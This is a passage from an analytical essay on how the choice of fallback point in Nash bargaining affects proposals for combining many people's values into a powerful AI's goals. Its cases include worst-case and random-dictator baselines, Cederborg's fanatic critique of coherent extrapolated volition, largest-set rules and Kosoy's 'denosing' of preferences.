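Proposition 3 extends the result to other disagreement points. We extend the line through the two options in both directions until each end reaches one party's disagreement utility. On this longer line, the disagreement point is the worst-case point, so Proposition 1 applies and the solution divides the line in proportion to the weights. If the dividing point lies between the two real options, it is the answer. If it lies beyond one of them, that option is the answer by Lemma 2, because it is the closest the parties can get to the dividing point.

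For the monument, let α be the amount by which A prefers a bare square to the fallback, and β the amount by which B prefers a monument to the fallback. If p is A's share of the weight that A and B have between them, the solution is

m = p(1 + α + β) − α,

or the nearest of 0 and 1 when this falls outside that range. The worst-case point sets α and β to zero, which leaves m = p.

When sixty people and forty others disagree over how to spend a budget, and each side's utility is linear in its share, dividing the money 60:40 gives the same expected utilities as a 60:40 lottery for all of it, so the two options have the same Nash product. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people drawn to splitting a donation would be just as happy to toss a weighted coin for the whole sum. This objection is fair, but it applies equally to any rule that depends only on expected utilities, including the utilitarian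 sum.

### Outcomes that nobody would choose

A more damaging problem is that the worst-case point depends on the worst options, even if nobody would ever choose them. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Abdullah has to fund one of four projects and is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. The projects are cash transfers to poor communities, leaflets promoting veganism, an attempt to eradicate a disease locally, and a migraine study that would inject rats with huge numbers of random chemicals. The table gives each project's value on the two views and its Nash product, measured from the worst-case point with equal weights.

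| Project | Value (all animals, humans only) | Product without the rat study | Product with the rat study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10, 10 | 0 | 600 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disease eradication | 15, 9 | 45 | 585 |
| Rat study | −50, 0 | not available | 0 |

Without the rat study, the worst-case point is (10, 0) and Abdullah should fund disease eradication. Adding the rat study lowers the point to (−50, 0), and the money goes to cash transfers instead. Both views rank the rat study last or joint last, yet adding it changes which of the other projects wins. A powerful AI could bring about far worse things than a cruel experiment, so the worst-case point for its choices would depend heavily on terrible outcomes that no stakeholder wants.

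Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore see a reason to consider only outcomes on the Pareto frontier when finding each party's worst outcome. In Abdullah's case this gives (10, 0) with or without the rat study. The method works well for two parties, but with three it can make the product zero again. When the town's clinic has its own budget, every Pareto optimal outcome includes the full clinic, so C's lowest utility on the frontier is 1, which is also C's maximum. C's gain is then zero, so the product is zero whatever the chance of a monument. The designer could drop C from the product once the clinic is secure, but would first have to notice the problem.

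The answer also depends on how many decisions the designer puts into one problem. In another of their examples, Jenny must choose between killing one person and letting two die, and between giving a million dollars to homeless people and spending it on preventing human extinction. She gives equal weight to two moral theories that disagree on both questions, and the stakes are much higher on one question under the first theory and on the other under the second. If Jenny treats the questions separately, she should toss a coin for each under Proposition 1, which gives both theories an expected utility of 0 on the paper's numbers. If she treats them together, she can follow each theory on the question where its stakes are higher, and both get 9. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this as a serious defect, since nobody can put every decision into a single calculation. It is therefore better for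 a designer to settle disputes in large bundles, because with the worst-case point an isolated yes-or-no question can be settled only by lottery.

### Everyone dying

In another proposal for an AI system with many users, Vanessa Kosoy uses everyone dying as the disagreement point. Kosoy assumes that if nobody builds an AI with acceptable goals, someone will build one that kills everyone, so this is a realistic outcome without an agreement. Almost everyone prefers a wide range of futures to that, so large joint gains should exist. This disagreement point also ensures that no user ends up with a future they consider worse than death.

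Suppose A, B and C each assign everyone dying a utility of −1. A's gain is then m + 1, B's is 2 − m and C's is h + 1, and the product is largest at m = ½ with the full clinic. Now suppose that A minds dying much less and puts it at −0.1. With α = 0.1 and β = 1, the formula gives m = ½ × 2.1 − 0.1 = 0.95, and the town almost certainly builds the monument. A wants the monument no more than before. A gains because the fallback is less of a threat to A than to B, which leaves B in what Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call a weak bargaining position. (If the clinic depends on the donor, C's interest in a compromise is just enough to hold m at one half.)

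The problem is worse with more realistic numbers, because most people care far more about staying alive than about a monument. If A and B both put death at −100, m is again one half. If A puts it at −99 instead, m rises to 1, so a one per cent difference in how much they mind dying decides the whole dispute.

When all the available outcomes are far above the fallback, the logarithm of each person's gain is almost a straight line over the range in dispute. Maximizing the product is then nearly the same as maximizing a sum in which each person's utility is divided by the value they place on survival. For two directly opposed stakeholders, maximizing a sum gives one of them everything unless their weights balance. The Nash product normally favours compromise because it is very sensitive to changes in gains near zero, but a terrible fallback keeps everyone's gains far from zero.

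Weights offer limited protection. A condition derived by Greaves and Cotton-Barratt implies that A gets the monument for certain if the ratio of A's weight to B's exceeds (1 + α)/β. Even with only 1% of their combined weight, A gets the monument for certain if A considers everyone dying no worse than a bare square and B minds dying more than 99 times as much as losing the dispute. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss this as a form of fanaticism, in which a view with very little support determines the decision, and say it is unclear whether real cases meet the condition. They plausibly would if the fallback is death, since B could easily mind dying more than 99 times as much as losing a dispute over a monument.

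A team that built a "moral parliament" tool ran into the same sensitivity. The tool represents different moral outlooks as delegates who divide a charitable budget, and Nash bargaining is one of the methods it offers. A team member reported that the results depended heavily on the fallback, and that real bargains could be rare under plausible fallbacks. The team member was responding to *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (John, 2025), which argues for giving everyone's values a say in what advanced AI does, partly as a hedge against one mistaken moral theory taking control.

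In an example from the same exchange, two outlooks must be combined to choose between options X and Y. One gives weight to everyone's suffering in proportion to its amount, and the other gives weight mainly to what happens nearby.

| Option | Gains over the status quo | Product | Gains over the worst possible outcome | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 and 10 | 20 | 10,002 and 12 | about 120,000 |
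| Y | 4 and 6 | 24 | 10,004 and 8 | about 80,000 |

Compared with X, option Y doubles the first outlook's gain over the status quo and cuts the second's by 40%, so Y has the larger product. If gains are measured from the worst possible outcome instead, Y raises the first outlook's gain by only 0.02% and cuts the second's by a third, so X has a much larger product. The outlook that most wants to avoid a catastrophe therefore loses nearly all its influence over everything else. The figures are invented and come from an informal report about dividing a budget, but the arithmetic applies to any fallback that one stakeholder fears much more than another.

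Antinatalists believe that bringing people into existence is wrong, and a few would prefer extinction to any future that contains people. If extinction is also an available outcome, a single such person makes it the only permitted one.

Kosoy answers that very few people would stick to such a view, and that a designer could limit the influence of those who did. Another participant in that discussion doubted that careful thought would remove the problem, because people often reason their way into unusual moral positions they would never have absorbed from their surroundings. The worst-case point deals with antinatalists without excluding anyone, since they too have something worse to fear, such as a vast and miserable population. But if the only options were survival and extinction, and one person in ten thousand preferred extinction, Proposition 1 would give extinction a probability of one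 in ten thousand.

### The world without the AI

The status quo, or the world as it would be without the AI, is an appealing fallback because people already have some idea of what it is like, and everyone has a reason to accept a system that leaves nobody below it. But this fallback also caused the trouble in the monument example. Anyone who is content with how things are can refuse every change, and in a large population someone will be content with almost any feature of the present.

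Thomas Cederborg, who studies which goals would be safe to give a powerful AI, has argued that two people could rule out every improvement. In his example, Gregg and Jeff both believe that heretics must suffer, but they define heresy differently, and everyone alive is a heretic to at least one of them. Anything that makes a person's life better therefore makes the world worse by Gregg's standards or by Jeff's. Both also consider a powerful AI that neglects its duty to punish heretics worse than no AI, so they would reject one that left everyone's life as it is, and no outcome with the AI in it is permitted.

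The case depends on both men refusing every bribe. A critic replied that some deals still benefit everyone as long as the gains are larger than people's wish to harm one another. In a simplified version of the critic's example, a machine can make twenty cakes for nine heretics and one fanatic. Each heretic's utility is the number of cakes they receive, and the fanatic's is the number he receives minus the number that go to heretics. Giving each heretic one cake and the fanatic eleven makes everybody better off.

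That division is also the Nash solution with equal weights. If each heretic gets x cakes, the fanatic gains (20 − 9x) − 9x = 20 − 18x, and x⁹ × (20 − 18x) is largest at x = 1. If the fanatic cared only about his own cake, the product would be x⁹ × (20 − 9x), which is largest at x = 2, so each of the ten people would get two cakes. The fanatic therefore gets nine more cakes by being hostile, and each heretic gets half as many. The critic conceded that the result was not especially fair.

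Cederborg responds that fanatics who accept bribes don't affect the original argument, since two who refuse are enough to block everything. The critic pointed out that even fanatics tolerate trade that benefits people they consider heretics. This suggests that most of them would accept a bribe, but the fallback works only if all of them would, and nobody can be confident of that for a population of billions.

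The critic also proposed a different baseline, in which the AI exists but does nothing, so that nobody can reject an outcome merely because the AI exists. Cederborg replied that some people would not see a completely inactive AI as in charge of anything, so they would accept the baseline but still object to being ruled by an impious AI as soon as it acted.

Making the fallback worse doesn't necessarily help. Cederborg considers a baseline in which the AI makes everyone feel as if they were on fire for as long as possible. Even then, relieving anybody's pain would offend either Gregg or Jeff, so no improvement would be permitted. The worst-case point avoids this deadlock because it gives Gregg, Jeff and their victims each their own lowest utility, rather than describing a single outcome, so some lottery benefits all of them.

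That may not be an improvement. Suppose Gregg's only wish is for a particular heretic to suffer, the heretic's only wish is not to suffer, and the two have equal weight. They are directly opposed, like A and B, so Proposition 1 gives the heretic a 50% chance of torment. The worst-case point makes the product usable here by treating tormentor and victim as having equally good claims. Under the world-without-AI fallback, the rule would have deadlocked and left the heretic alone.

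### Each group spending its own share

A designer could instead ask what would happen if each group received a share of the available resources and used it as it liked. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, start from a similar idea about charity. In their example, Jane is undecided between a moral theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. They find it attractive for her to divide her money in proportion to her confidence in each theory, which gives both some influence without requiring a common scale for their values.

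Dividing resources between directly opposed theories is wasteful. In a case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane gives equal weight to antinatalism and to a utilitarian theory that favours more births. Half her money would pay for fertility treatment and the other half for contraception that prevents as many births as the treatment adds, so the two would cancel out. Bed nets against malaria have some value on both theories, and both would do better if Jane spent everything on nets. Yet each theory favours spending its own half on changing the number of births, whatever happens to the other half. An agreement to fund nets solves this problem, which is why Kaczmarek and colleagues treat decisions under moral uncertainty as a bargain between theories.

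This disagreement point has an advantage over the status quo, because the more resources two groups would waste on fighting each other, the more they can gain from a truce. But there still has to be something that both of them want. If A would spend money on putting up a monument and B on taking it down, a truce frees money to clean the square, but that helps only if both care about a clean square. If they care only about the monument, neither gains from the truce, and the product is still zero. A group might also threaten to spend its share on harming others to improve its bargaining position.

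If each group's fallback is to spend its own share of the budget, groups that want different things rather than opposite things may have little to bargain over. The moral parliament team began with this fallback. The tool often had a project well suited to each delegate's outlook, so every delegate preferred its own share to any adjustment. In one exercise, however, delegates dividing money among projects for chickens, fish, shrimp and insects agreed to give up the money for fish to increase the other three amounts. When the team instead measured gains from a neutral zero, the delegates reached compromises, but many would have preferred their own share.

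If nobody can improve on a fair division without hurting someone else, the division may be a good answer even though there are no trades to make. A greater difficulty is that many decisions can't be divided. Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that nobody can half push a man in front of a runaway trolley, and the town can't both build a monument for A and leave the square bare for B.

Other decisions can be divided only with terrible results. In another of their cases, ten giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another, with a flood on the way. One moral theory favours using the available bricks to protect the giraffes, and the other the canaries. If the bricks are split equally between the theories, the debris makes the flood worse and all the animals die. Blocking neither shaft saves six giraffes and twelve canaries. With equal weights, this option has the largest Nash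 product when the disagreement point is the death of all the animals, so bargaining does well here. Giving each side its own share is therefore most useful as a fallback when acting separately would be bad for everybody, because that is when people have most reason to agree.

### Choosing the reference point and the outcome together

All of these proposals require someone to pick the fallback. Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, tries to derive it from the feasible set. In Vartiainen's example, two roommates share the only available flat in town and can't agree on rules for cleaning, music and guests. Without an agreement they will still live together, but nobody knows on what terms, so the disagreement utilities are missing from the problem.

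The method looks for two outcomes at once, a solution s and a reference point r, with s at least as good as r for both people. It maximises

(s₁ − r₁) × (s₂ − r₂)

over all such pairs. The solution is then the ordinary Nash solution with r as the fallback. Vartiainen proves that this is the only method that satisfies Nash's four axioms once each is restated for the choice of a pair. In particular, units still don't matter, and a designer can no longer favour anyone by moving the fallback.

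The theorem covers two people, and it assumes that one available outcome is better for both than another. Directly opposed stakeholders never have such a pair, so the method doesn't apply to them. If we applied it anyway, s and r would have to give the same utilities, and every choice would have a product of zero.

The theorem applies to A and B if they share even a small interest, but it doesn't settle their dispute. Suppose a clean square is worth e to each of them and is funded separately. The best pair then consists of a clean square and a dirty one, because that is the only way for both to gain. If the chance of a monument differs between the two outcomes by t, the product is (e + t)(e − t) = e² − t², which is largest when t is zero. The chance itself doesn't appear in this expression, so under this method the square should be cleaned, and every chance of a monument from 0 to 1 is equally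 good.

### The reason to take part

The worst-case point handles direct opposition most reliably, but it loses the guarantee that made Nash bargaining attractive to contractualists. If the square is bare today, B has everything B wants. Under the worst-case point, B faces a 50% chance of a monument and is assured only that the result will be no worse than the worst available outcome. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't have to worry about this because moral theories in one person's mind can't leave a negotiation, whereas people can if they have any power to stop the system from being built.

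A designer might measure gains from the worst-case point but still guarantee that nobody ends up below the status quo. This works if the status quo is a coin toss over the monument and the clinic has its own budget. A and B then each gain one half, and the product rises with the size of the clinic. It doesn't help with the donor's clinic when the square is bare, because B still refuses any chance of a monument. Changing what is maximized can't solve this, because the guarantee itself fixes the chance of a monument at its status quo level.

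The value of the guarantee depends on whether people could actually refuse. If a company or government is going to deploy a powerful AI regardless, B has no veto to give up. In the discussion of the parliament tool, one supporter of Nash bargaining regretted losing the guarantee but cared more about the extra weight that the product gives to people whose preferences are least satisfied.

Ng (1981), in *Bentham or Nash?*, objects to that extra weight because a barely perceptible change for someone at a very low level of welfare can outweigh enormous changes for other people. Raising one person's gain from 0.001 to 0.002 doubles the product, which is enough to offset halving anyone else's gain. Many people would accept some version of this priority for someone who is starving. But with the worst-case point, a low gain means only that a person is close to the worst outcome available to them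 in this decision. A, who lives comfortably and is about to lose an argument over a monument, would have the same claim to priority as someone about to lose their only meal. Telling the two apart requires comparing how much each has at stake, which the product was supposed to make unnecessary.

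## A random dictator as the fallback

Another possible fallback is a lottery in which one stakeholder is drawn at random and chooses the outcome alone. The random-dictator point consists of the utility each stakeholder could expect before the draw. Nobody has to hold the lottery, because it only sets the baseline for measuring gains.

A random dictator looks like a fair fallback because everyone has the same chance of being drawn. A group's influence grows with its size, and even a minority that would lose every vote has some influence. Unlike the worst-case point, the random-dictator point depends only on what each person would choose, so Abdullah's rat study would not change it.

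A random dictator fallback doesn't resolve direct opposition, however. If A and B are equally likely to decide about the monument, the fallback is a coin toss that the town could hold, so the Nash product is still zero. But C can still get the donor's full clinic, as with any coin-toss default.

### From moral theories to people

The idea came to AI from a problem about a single person's moral doubts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, imagines a parliament where each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and then vote. Under ordinary majority voting, the delegates of a theory with 51% of the seats could ignore all the others, so Bostrom has the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes. Unknown to them, the option with the most votes always wins. Bostrom calls the model a metaphor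 that is probably not exactly correct.

In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) turn the metaphor into a more definite proposal. They argue that voting by lot protects minorities and encourages compromise, since even a few votes for an option give those who dread it a reason to negotiate. In their example, Kira is choosing dinner and divides her confidence among four moral views. The view with the most delegates, 40 out of 100, favours pork pie, which the other three strongly oppose. Ten delegates object just as strongly to linguine with clams. The parliament probably settles on lentil curry, which is few delegates' first choice but which none strongly opposes.

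Newberry and Ord dislike the name "random dictator" for this method, because a delegate may vote for a compromise reached beforehand. But a delegate who rejects every deal can still vote for a favourite option, giving it a chance of winning equal to one vote's share. The others must bargain against that alternative, so the random-dictator point serves as the fallback even if the delegates end up voting for a compromise.

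The 2016 entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in mathematics and AI safety, applied the parliament to people. It describes a proposal by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for what an extremely advanced AI should do if its designers could reliably give it any goal. The AI would do what most existing people would agree on if they knew what it knew, had considered all the arguments, and had better self-knowledge and self-control.

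Arbital cites Bostrom's parliament to explain why this need not mean majority rule. Delegates can use much of their limited influence on the issues they care about most, so a small group strongly opposed to hurting animals could prevail over a majority with little to gain from hurting them. The same feature could help a small group that strongly wants to hurt people. Some people do want others to suffer, but this was less of a concern for Bostrom because moral theories, even if they disagree about everything, don't usually call for the suffering of other theories' supporters.

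### A few fanatics

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg (2023) shows what could happen if an AI used this parliament to combine the values of billions of people. Cederborg assumes that a delegate represents each person perfectly, and that the delegates vote once, on which AI to build next.

A small number of fanatics consider everyone else a heretic and want the AI to hurt all heretics as much as possible. They hold this as a moral conviction and are not bluffing to get a better deal. But they would trade a small chance of this maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one.

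All delegates must negotiate as if the vote were decided by lottery. Both the fanatics' and the heretics' delegates therefore believe that voting for the maximum punishment gives it some chance of happening. The heretics can remove that chance only by offering the fanatics something they like better. If most heretics consider a small chance of the maximum punishment worse than a large chance of the lesser one, their delegates will agree to vote for the lesser punishment, which then wins with nearly everyone's support.

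The lesser punishment can be extremely bad if the AI can think of something far worse. In Cederborg's illustration, the AI creates a quadrillion minds for each heretic, designed so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and tortures those minds for a quadrillion subjective years. The heretics' delegates agree to this to avoid a lottery that nobody was going to hold. In the actual vote, a few ballots for the maximum punishment could not have won. But if the delegates knew that, any solid majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else, which the imaginary lottery was meant to prevent.

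Yudkowsky accepted the argument and added a note to the Arbital entry in 2023. The note traces the problem to what it calls negative skew, meaning that the resources a friend could use to make someone's life better by 1 unit would let an enemy make it worse by 100. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, and that for the other 99% this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Let heaven be worth 1 to the majority and nothing at all be worth 0. The majority's expected utility from the lottery is then

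0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01.

This is below zero, so the majority would rather have nothing than face the lottery. The hostile 1% could demand all the resources in exchange for doing no harm, and the majority would be better off accepting. Yudkowsky considers this more than enough reason not to start negotiations from a random dictator. He adds that anyone who can't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement the proposal.

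### What the product would select

The note shows what the majority would accept if it had to, which may differ from what the Nash solution would give it. Neither Cederborg nor Yudkowsky calculates that solution, but doing so requires only one more assumption. Suppose the hostile group values harmless control of all resources at 1, the same as creating hell, and values having nothing at 0. If it gets a share x of the resources, its utility is x and the majority's is 1 − x.

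The hostile group's fallback is a 1% chance of getting its way, worth 0.01. Its gain is therefore x − 0.01, and the majority's is 1 − x + 0.01. With weights in proportion to numbers, the Nash product is

(x − 0.01)^0.01 × (1.01 − x)^0.99.

The two gains always add up to 1, so the product is largest when they match the weights. Then x − 0.01 = 0.01, so x = 0.02. The hostile group gets 2% of the resources and the majority keeps 98%. If the hostile group took everything, the majority would only just accept the deal because it would gain almost nothing, and the product would be much smaller.

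The hostile group still gains from its hostility. If its members only wanted resources for themselves, the lottery would give them 1% and they would have nothing to threaten anyone with. More generally, if a hostile group makes up a fraction p of the population and hell is H times as bad for the others as heaven is good, the Nash solution gives the group a share of p + p²H, and the others would give up at most p + pH. Both stop at 1, when the group has everything.

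| Hostile group | Badness of hell (H) | Most the others would give up | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 100 | everything | 2% |
| 1% | 1,000 | everything | 11% |
| 1% | 10,000 | everything | everything |
| 10% | 100 | everything | everything |
| 20% | 10 | everything | 60% |

The last row fits a case that a reader of Cederborg's post suggested, in which one of five people with a cake is a sadist who likes spanking the others. In this case, the other four would share the cake equally, while the sadist values spanking them as much as having all the cake but can't do both. The sadist's share of the cake then rises from a fifth to three fifths.

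The Nash product therefore gives real protection against small hostile groups when hell is only moderately worse than heaven is good, but not against large groups or extreme threats. Even in the moderate cases, this protection depends on the delegates reaching the Nash solution. Newberry and Ord don't specify which bargain their delegates would strike, and a hostile group able to make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer would get everything in five of the six rows.

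The calculation also shows why one of their safeguards fails here. They argue that the parliament resists fanaticism because a theory can't gain influence by treating its own stakes as enormous. The Nash solution resists this too, since multiplying the hostile group's utilities by a million wouldn't change the outcome. But H measures how badly the victims would suffer, so a group gains influence when other people have more to fear from it, however strongly it feels.

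Measuring gains from the worst-case point makes this problem worse. The majority's fallback becomes the certainty of hell instead of a 1% chance of it, and the Nash solution then gives the hostile group a share of p + pH, as in the table's third column. In Yudkowsky's example, the 1% would get everything. The worst-case point settled the dispute between A and B most reliably, but it is much more dangerous than the random dictator when a few people want to hurt everyone else.

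### When punishment is all they want

The hostile group in the 2% calculation can be persuaded to compromise in exchange for resources. Cederborg's fanatics want heretics to suffer, and the outcome is much worse if that is all they want.

Suppose first that their utility is the probability of hell. They are then directly opposed to the majority, and the product is zero at every permitted outcome. The majority has nothing to offer them, so the only permitted outcome is a 1% chance of hell, or something that both sides value the same as that chance. The majority's expected utility is −0.01, slightly worse than having no future, compared with 0.98 in the earlier case.

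A lesser punishment gives the two sides something to agree on. Suppose the fanatics value it half as highly as the maximum punishment, and the maximum is 100 times as bad for the heretics, with both punishments compared to the future they would otherwise have had. The heretics would then be roughly indifferent between the lesser punishment for certain and a 1% chance of the maximum. The weighted Nash solution instead gives them about a 3% chance of the lesser punishment and a 97% chance of a good future. If the maximum is 1,000 times as bad, the chance of the lesser punishment rises to 12%, and at 10,000 times it is certain.

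So Cederborg's conclusion can also hold for the Nash solution, but only if the difference between the two punishments is much greater. Cederborg expects it to be vast. In the illustration, the lesser punishment includes only horrors that the heretic can comprehend, while the maximum would use everything that a far more capable AI could invent.

### The replies

As of December 2026, the replies to Cederborg's post mostly dispute how far its assumptions apply. One commenter doubts that anyone's utility function is unbounded. If there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be for someone, the maximum punishment can't always be thousands of times worse than the lesser one. Cederborg agrees that the heretics would not accept the lesser punishment if it were close to the limit, but doubts that any reasonable way of assigning utilities would put it there. Even with a limit, the fanatics could ask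 for a milder punishment that is further from it. Whether the objection works depends on how far the limit lies below an ordinary good life, which nobody has measured.

Another commenter argues that true fanatics are rare and so have few votes. This reply works better for the Nash solution than for Cederborg's original bargain, because the extra share gained by hostility shrinks with the square of the group's size. Under the original bargain, one fanatic in a million could make everyone else willing to give up everything if hell were about a million times as bad as heaven is good, but under the Nash solution it would have to be about a trillion times as bad. Cederborg is thinking of something more like one person in a hundred or a thousand, and objects to treating such numbers as negligible.

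The same commenter suspects that minds designed for wellbeing would be capable of about as much happiness as suffering, unlike minds shaped by evolution. If hell were only as bad as heaven is good, a hostile 1% would get 1.01% of the resources, and the problem would almost disappear. The commenter is not very confident of this symmetry, and rightly so, because a fanatic who won the lottery would decide which minds to create and would presumably choose those that could suffer most.

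The commenter guesses that nobody would want eternal torture for others after learning all the facts and thinking carefully, which is what Yudkowsky's proposal asks the AI to imagine. But *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that fanatics may endorse their values even after such idealisation, and that they tend to see compromise as betrayal. Nobody can run the idealisation to find out, so a designer who relies on it makes everyone's future depend on a guess about what the most hateful people would want.

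Cederborg thinks fanatics are only the most vivid case of the problem. In a milder case, a man called Steve wants everyone else punished but will drop the demand in return for extra resources, and he gets more if he wants a more severe punishment. In another case, the fanatics agree to spare heretics who convert, and those heretics vote to have the rest punished. Two animal rights activists, Todd and Jeff, can look identical in a political debate even though Todd only wants to end suffering and Jeff also wants meat-eaters punished. The parliament would give Jeff more influence than a large number of people like Todd.

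One participant in a related discussion wanted to keep the lottery but let the winner pick only an outcome that left nobody worse off than they would have been without the AI. This removes the threat of hell, since a fanatic who won could no longer hurt anyone. But it brings back the deadlock in which Gregg and Jeff between them reject every improvement.

Cederborg now considers the parliament unlikely to be built, because its flaw is known and few governments or companies would agree to reward people for wanting to hurt others. The remaining worry is that the flaw went unnoticed for years after the 2016 entry. In 2025 follow-up work, Cederborg argues that the underlying danger exists whenever an AI takes its goals from billions of people without giving individuals a real say over which preferences about them it adopts. Changing the fallback would not give them that say, so Cederborg proposes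 changing which preferences enter the bargain.

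## Leaving out or rewriting hostile preferences

All the fallbacks above accept people's preferences unchanged, including a wish to see someone else suffer. Another view is that the Nash product is a sound rule and the problem is the preferences that designers put into it. Utilitarians faced the same choice decades ago, when critics objected that adding up utilities gives a sadist's pleasure the same standing as a starving person's meal. Many concluded that people need rights to protect them from such preferences. Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, calls that conclusion premature because we can first try to clean up the preferences.

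Proposals to do this for bargaining range from a small change in whose gains count to a separate world for every person.

### Multiplying only the gains that are possible

Software for dividing up belongings already has a rule for cases where the product is always zero. *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) covers items that can't be split, such as jewellery and furniture. Each person spreads 1,000 points over the items, and the method picks the division with the largest product of everyone's points. If three heirs share two chairs, someone must go without, so every division has a product of zero. The method then finds the largest set of people who can all get something and maximises the product within that set, leaving everyone else with nothing.

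In this setting the rule stays fair even to the people it leaves out. An heir left with nothing can want at most one of the items her brother has. If she wanted two, the algorithm could give her one of them and still leave him with something he values. That would enlarge the set of people who get something they value, so the algorithm would already have done it. Caragiannis and colleagues consider it very unlikely in practice that someone must be left with nothing they value, and their guarantees hold whichever set the algorithm picks when several are equally large. The fair-division website Spliddit has used the method since 2016.

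An heir who gets no furniture is as well off as before, but in the monument case the town can make B worse off. A designer must therefore decide whether the fallback still protects people outside the chosen set. The table shows what the rule selects in either case.

| Fallback and clinic | Fallback protects everyone | Fallback protects only the chosen set |
|---|---|---|
| No monument, clinic has its own budget | No monument, full clinic | Monument, full clinic |
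| No monument, donor's clinic | No monument, no clinic | Coin toss, full clinic |
| Coin toss, clinic has its own budget | Coin toss, full clinic | Full clinic, and a tie-break decides the monument |

If the fallback protects everyone, the rule is the tie-break that Lensberg's axiom supports, and C gets the clinic whenever it has its own budget. But the rule can't save the donor's clinic, because B still has a veto.

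Without that protection, C gets the clinic in every row and B can lose everything. In the last row, A and C form one set of two and B and C form another, so an arbitrary choice between the two sets settles the whole dispute. On any question that directly divides people, the rule becomes majority voting. If sixty people want the monument and forty don't, the largest set contains the sixty, and the forty lose outright.

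*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), also by Cederborg, describes a possible result of this. Suppose 51% of people agree about everything and think it would be slightly nicer if a powerful AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. An AI that always chose the option that would win a head-to-head vote would hurt them, even though the majority's preference is weak. In ordinary politics, the majority would have to risk a civil war to get something it barely wanted.

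Even with the protection, the rule keeps the jump that arises when cleaning the square competes with the clinic for money. Once A and B have any interest in a clean square, however small, the largest set grows from C alone to all three people, and C loses two thirds of the budget. This happens because the rule counts everyone who gains equally, even someone who can gain almost nothing.

### Removing outliers

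Kosoy suggested a blunter fix for a system that serves everyone on Earth. Before the bargaining starts, the designer could filter out anyone whose values are so extreme that no agreement can satisfy both them and everyone else.

A critic in the same discussion thought some filtering would be unavoidable, since billions of people almost certainly include a few like this, but saw no principled place to draw the line. If the aim is to remove whoever keeps the bargain at the fallback, there is more than one choice. Removing either A or B ends the deadlock over the monument. When three departments share a fixed budget, removing any one lets the other two gain. A designer who removes as few people as possible is in effect using the largest-set rule, and has to break the same ties.

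The mathematics also cannot identify who is at fault. Vazirani's test for a degenerate problem produces weights that show who blocks a joint gain. If a man only wants to torment his neighbour and the neighbour only wants to be left alone, the test gives both of them positive weights, so telling them apart requires looking at what each one wants.

Filtering people by how unusual their values are would exclude some fanatics, but it would also have excluded the first people to object to slavery. Filtering by intelligence would be no better because, as the critic pointed out, careful reasoners also arrive at strange moralities.

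Filtering also does nothing about common hostility. Kosoy worried about notorious people whom millions would like to see punished. If the fallback is death, Nash bargaining guarantees them only an outcome no worse than death. If the fallback is the worst-case point, and a million people want one man punished while only he objects, then by Proposition 1 of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt he has about one chance in a million of escaping. A filter for outliers would keep the million's preferences and might remove his.

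### Ignoring what others experience

When another participant pressed this point, Kosoy proposed a formula that rewrites everyone's preferences in the same way. Let xᵢ stand for everything stakeholder i experiences over a lifetime, x₋ᵢ for the experiences of all the other stakeholders, and y for anything else people care about that nobody observes directly. Stakeholder i's utility is then uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ, y). The "denosing" operator Dᵢ, which makes a utility function less nosy, turns it into

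(Dᵢuᵢ)(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ, y) = max over x′ of uᵢ(xᵢ, x′, y),

where x′ ranges over every combination of experiences that the others could have. In words, we score each outcome as if everyone else's experiences were whatever i would most like them to be. What the others really experience no longer affects the score. Kosoy gives the example of a majority who are disgusted by gay sex and would prefer that it not happen anywhere. After denosing, their utilities no longer depend on other people's private lives.

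The stakeholders then bargain twice. In the first stage, they use the denosed utilities, with everyone dying as the disagreement point. The designer evaluates the resulting outcome using each person's original utilities, and these values become the disagreement point for the second stage, where people bargain with their original utilities, nosiness included.

When the nine heretics and one fanatic share twenty cakes, with no cakes as the fallback, ordinary Nash bargaining gives the fanatic eleven and each heretic one, because he minds every cake that goes to a heretic. Denosing calculates his utility as if the heretics got nothing, so it depends only on how many cakes he eats, and the first stage gives everyone two.

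That division is the fallback for the second stage, where the fanatic and the heretics are opposed again. A heretic can get a third cake only if someone else gives one up, and the fanatic can gain only if heretics lose some, so the product of their gains is zero again. But the deadlock now does very little harm, because everyone keeps their two cakes. The fanatic's hostility can still block further changes, but it no longer gets him nine extra cakes.

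The same thing happens with the monument, even though denosing doesn't change A's or B's preferences. Both preferences are about a square they will see for themselves. If all three people mind dying equally, the first stage selects a coin toss and the full clinic. A and B are still directly opposed in the second stage, so the coin toss remains, and C keeps the clinic.

The old fallback affects how decent the new one is. If A minds dying much less than B does, and the clinic has its own budget, the first stage favours A as strongly as ordinary bargaining from the same fallback would. The second stage can't correct this, because B could gain only if A lost.

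Two gaps remain in the mathematics. Suppose the fanatic doesn't care about cake and wants only that heretics go without. After denosing, he is equally satisfied by every outcome, so his gain is always zero and so is the first-stage product. Kosoy expects the second stage to produce trades. For example, Alice and Bob might each remove something from their own world that the other hates, if neither cares much about keeping it. But if the fanatic and the heretics are deadlocked, the second-stage product is zero with or without that trade. The largest-set rule closes both gaps, as long as the fallback continues to protect the people the rule leaves out.

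### Wanting to experience someone's suffering

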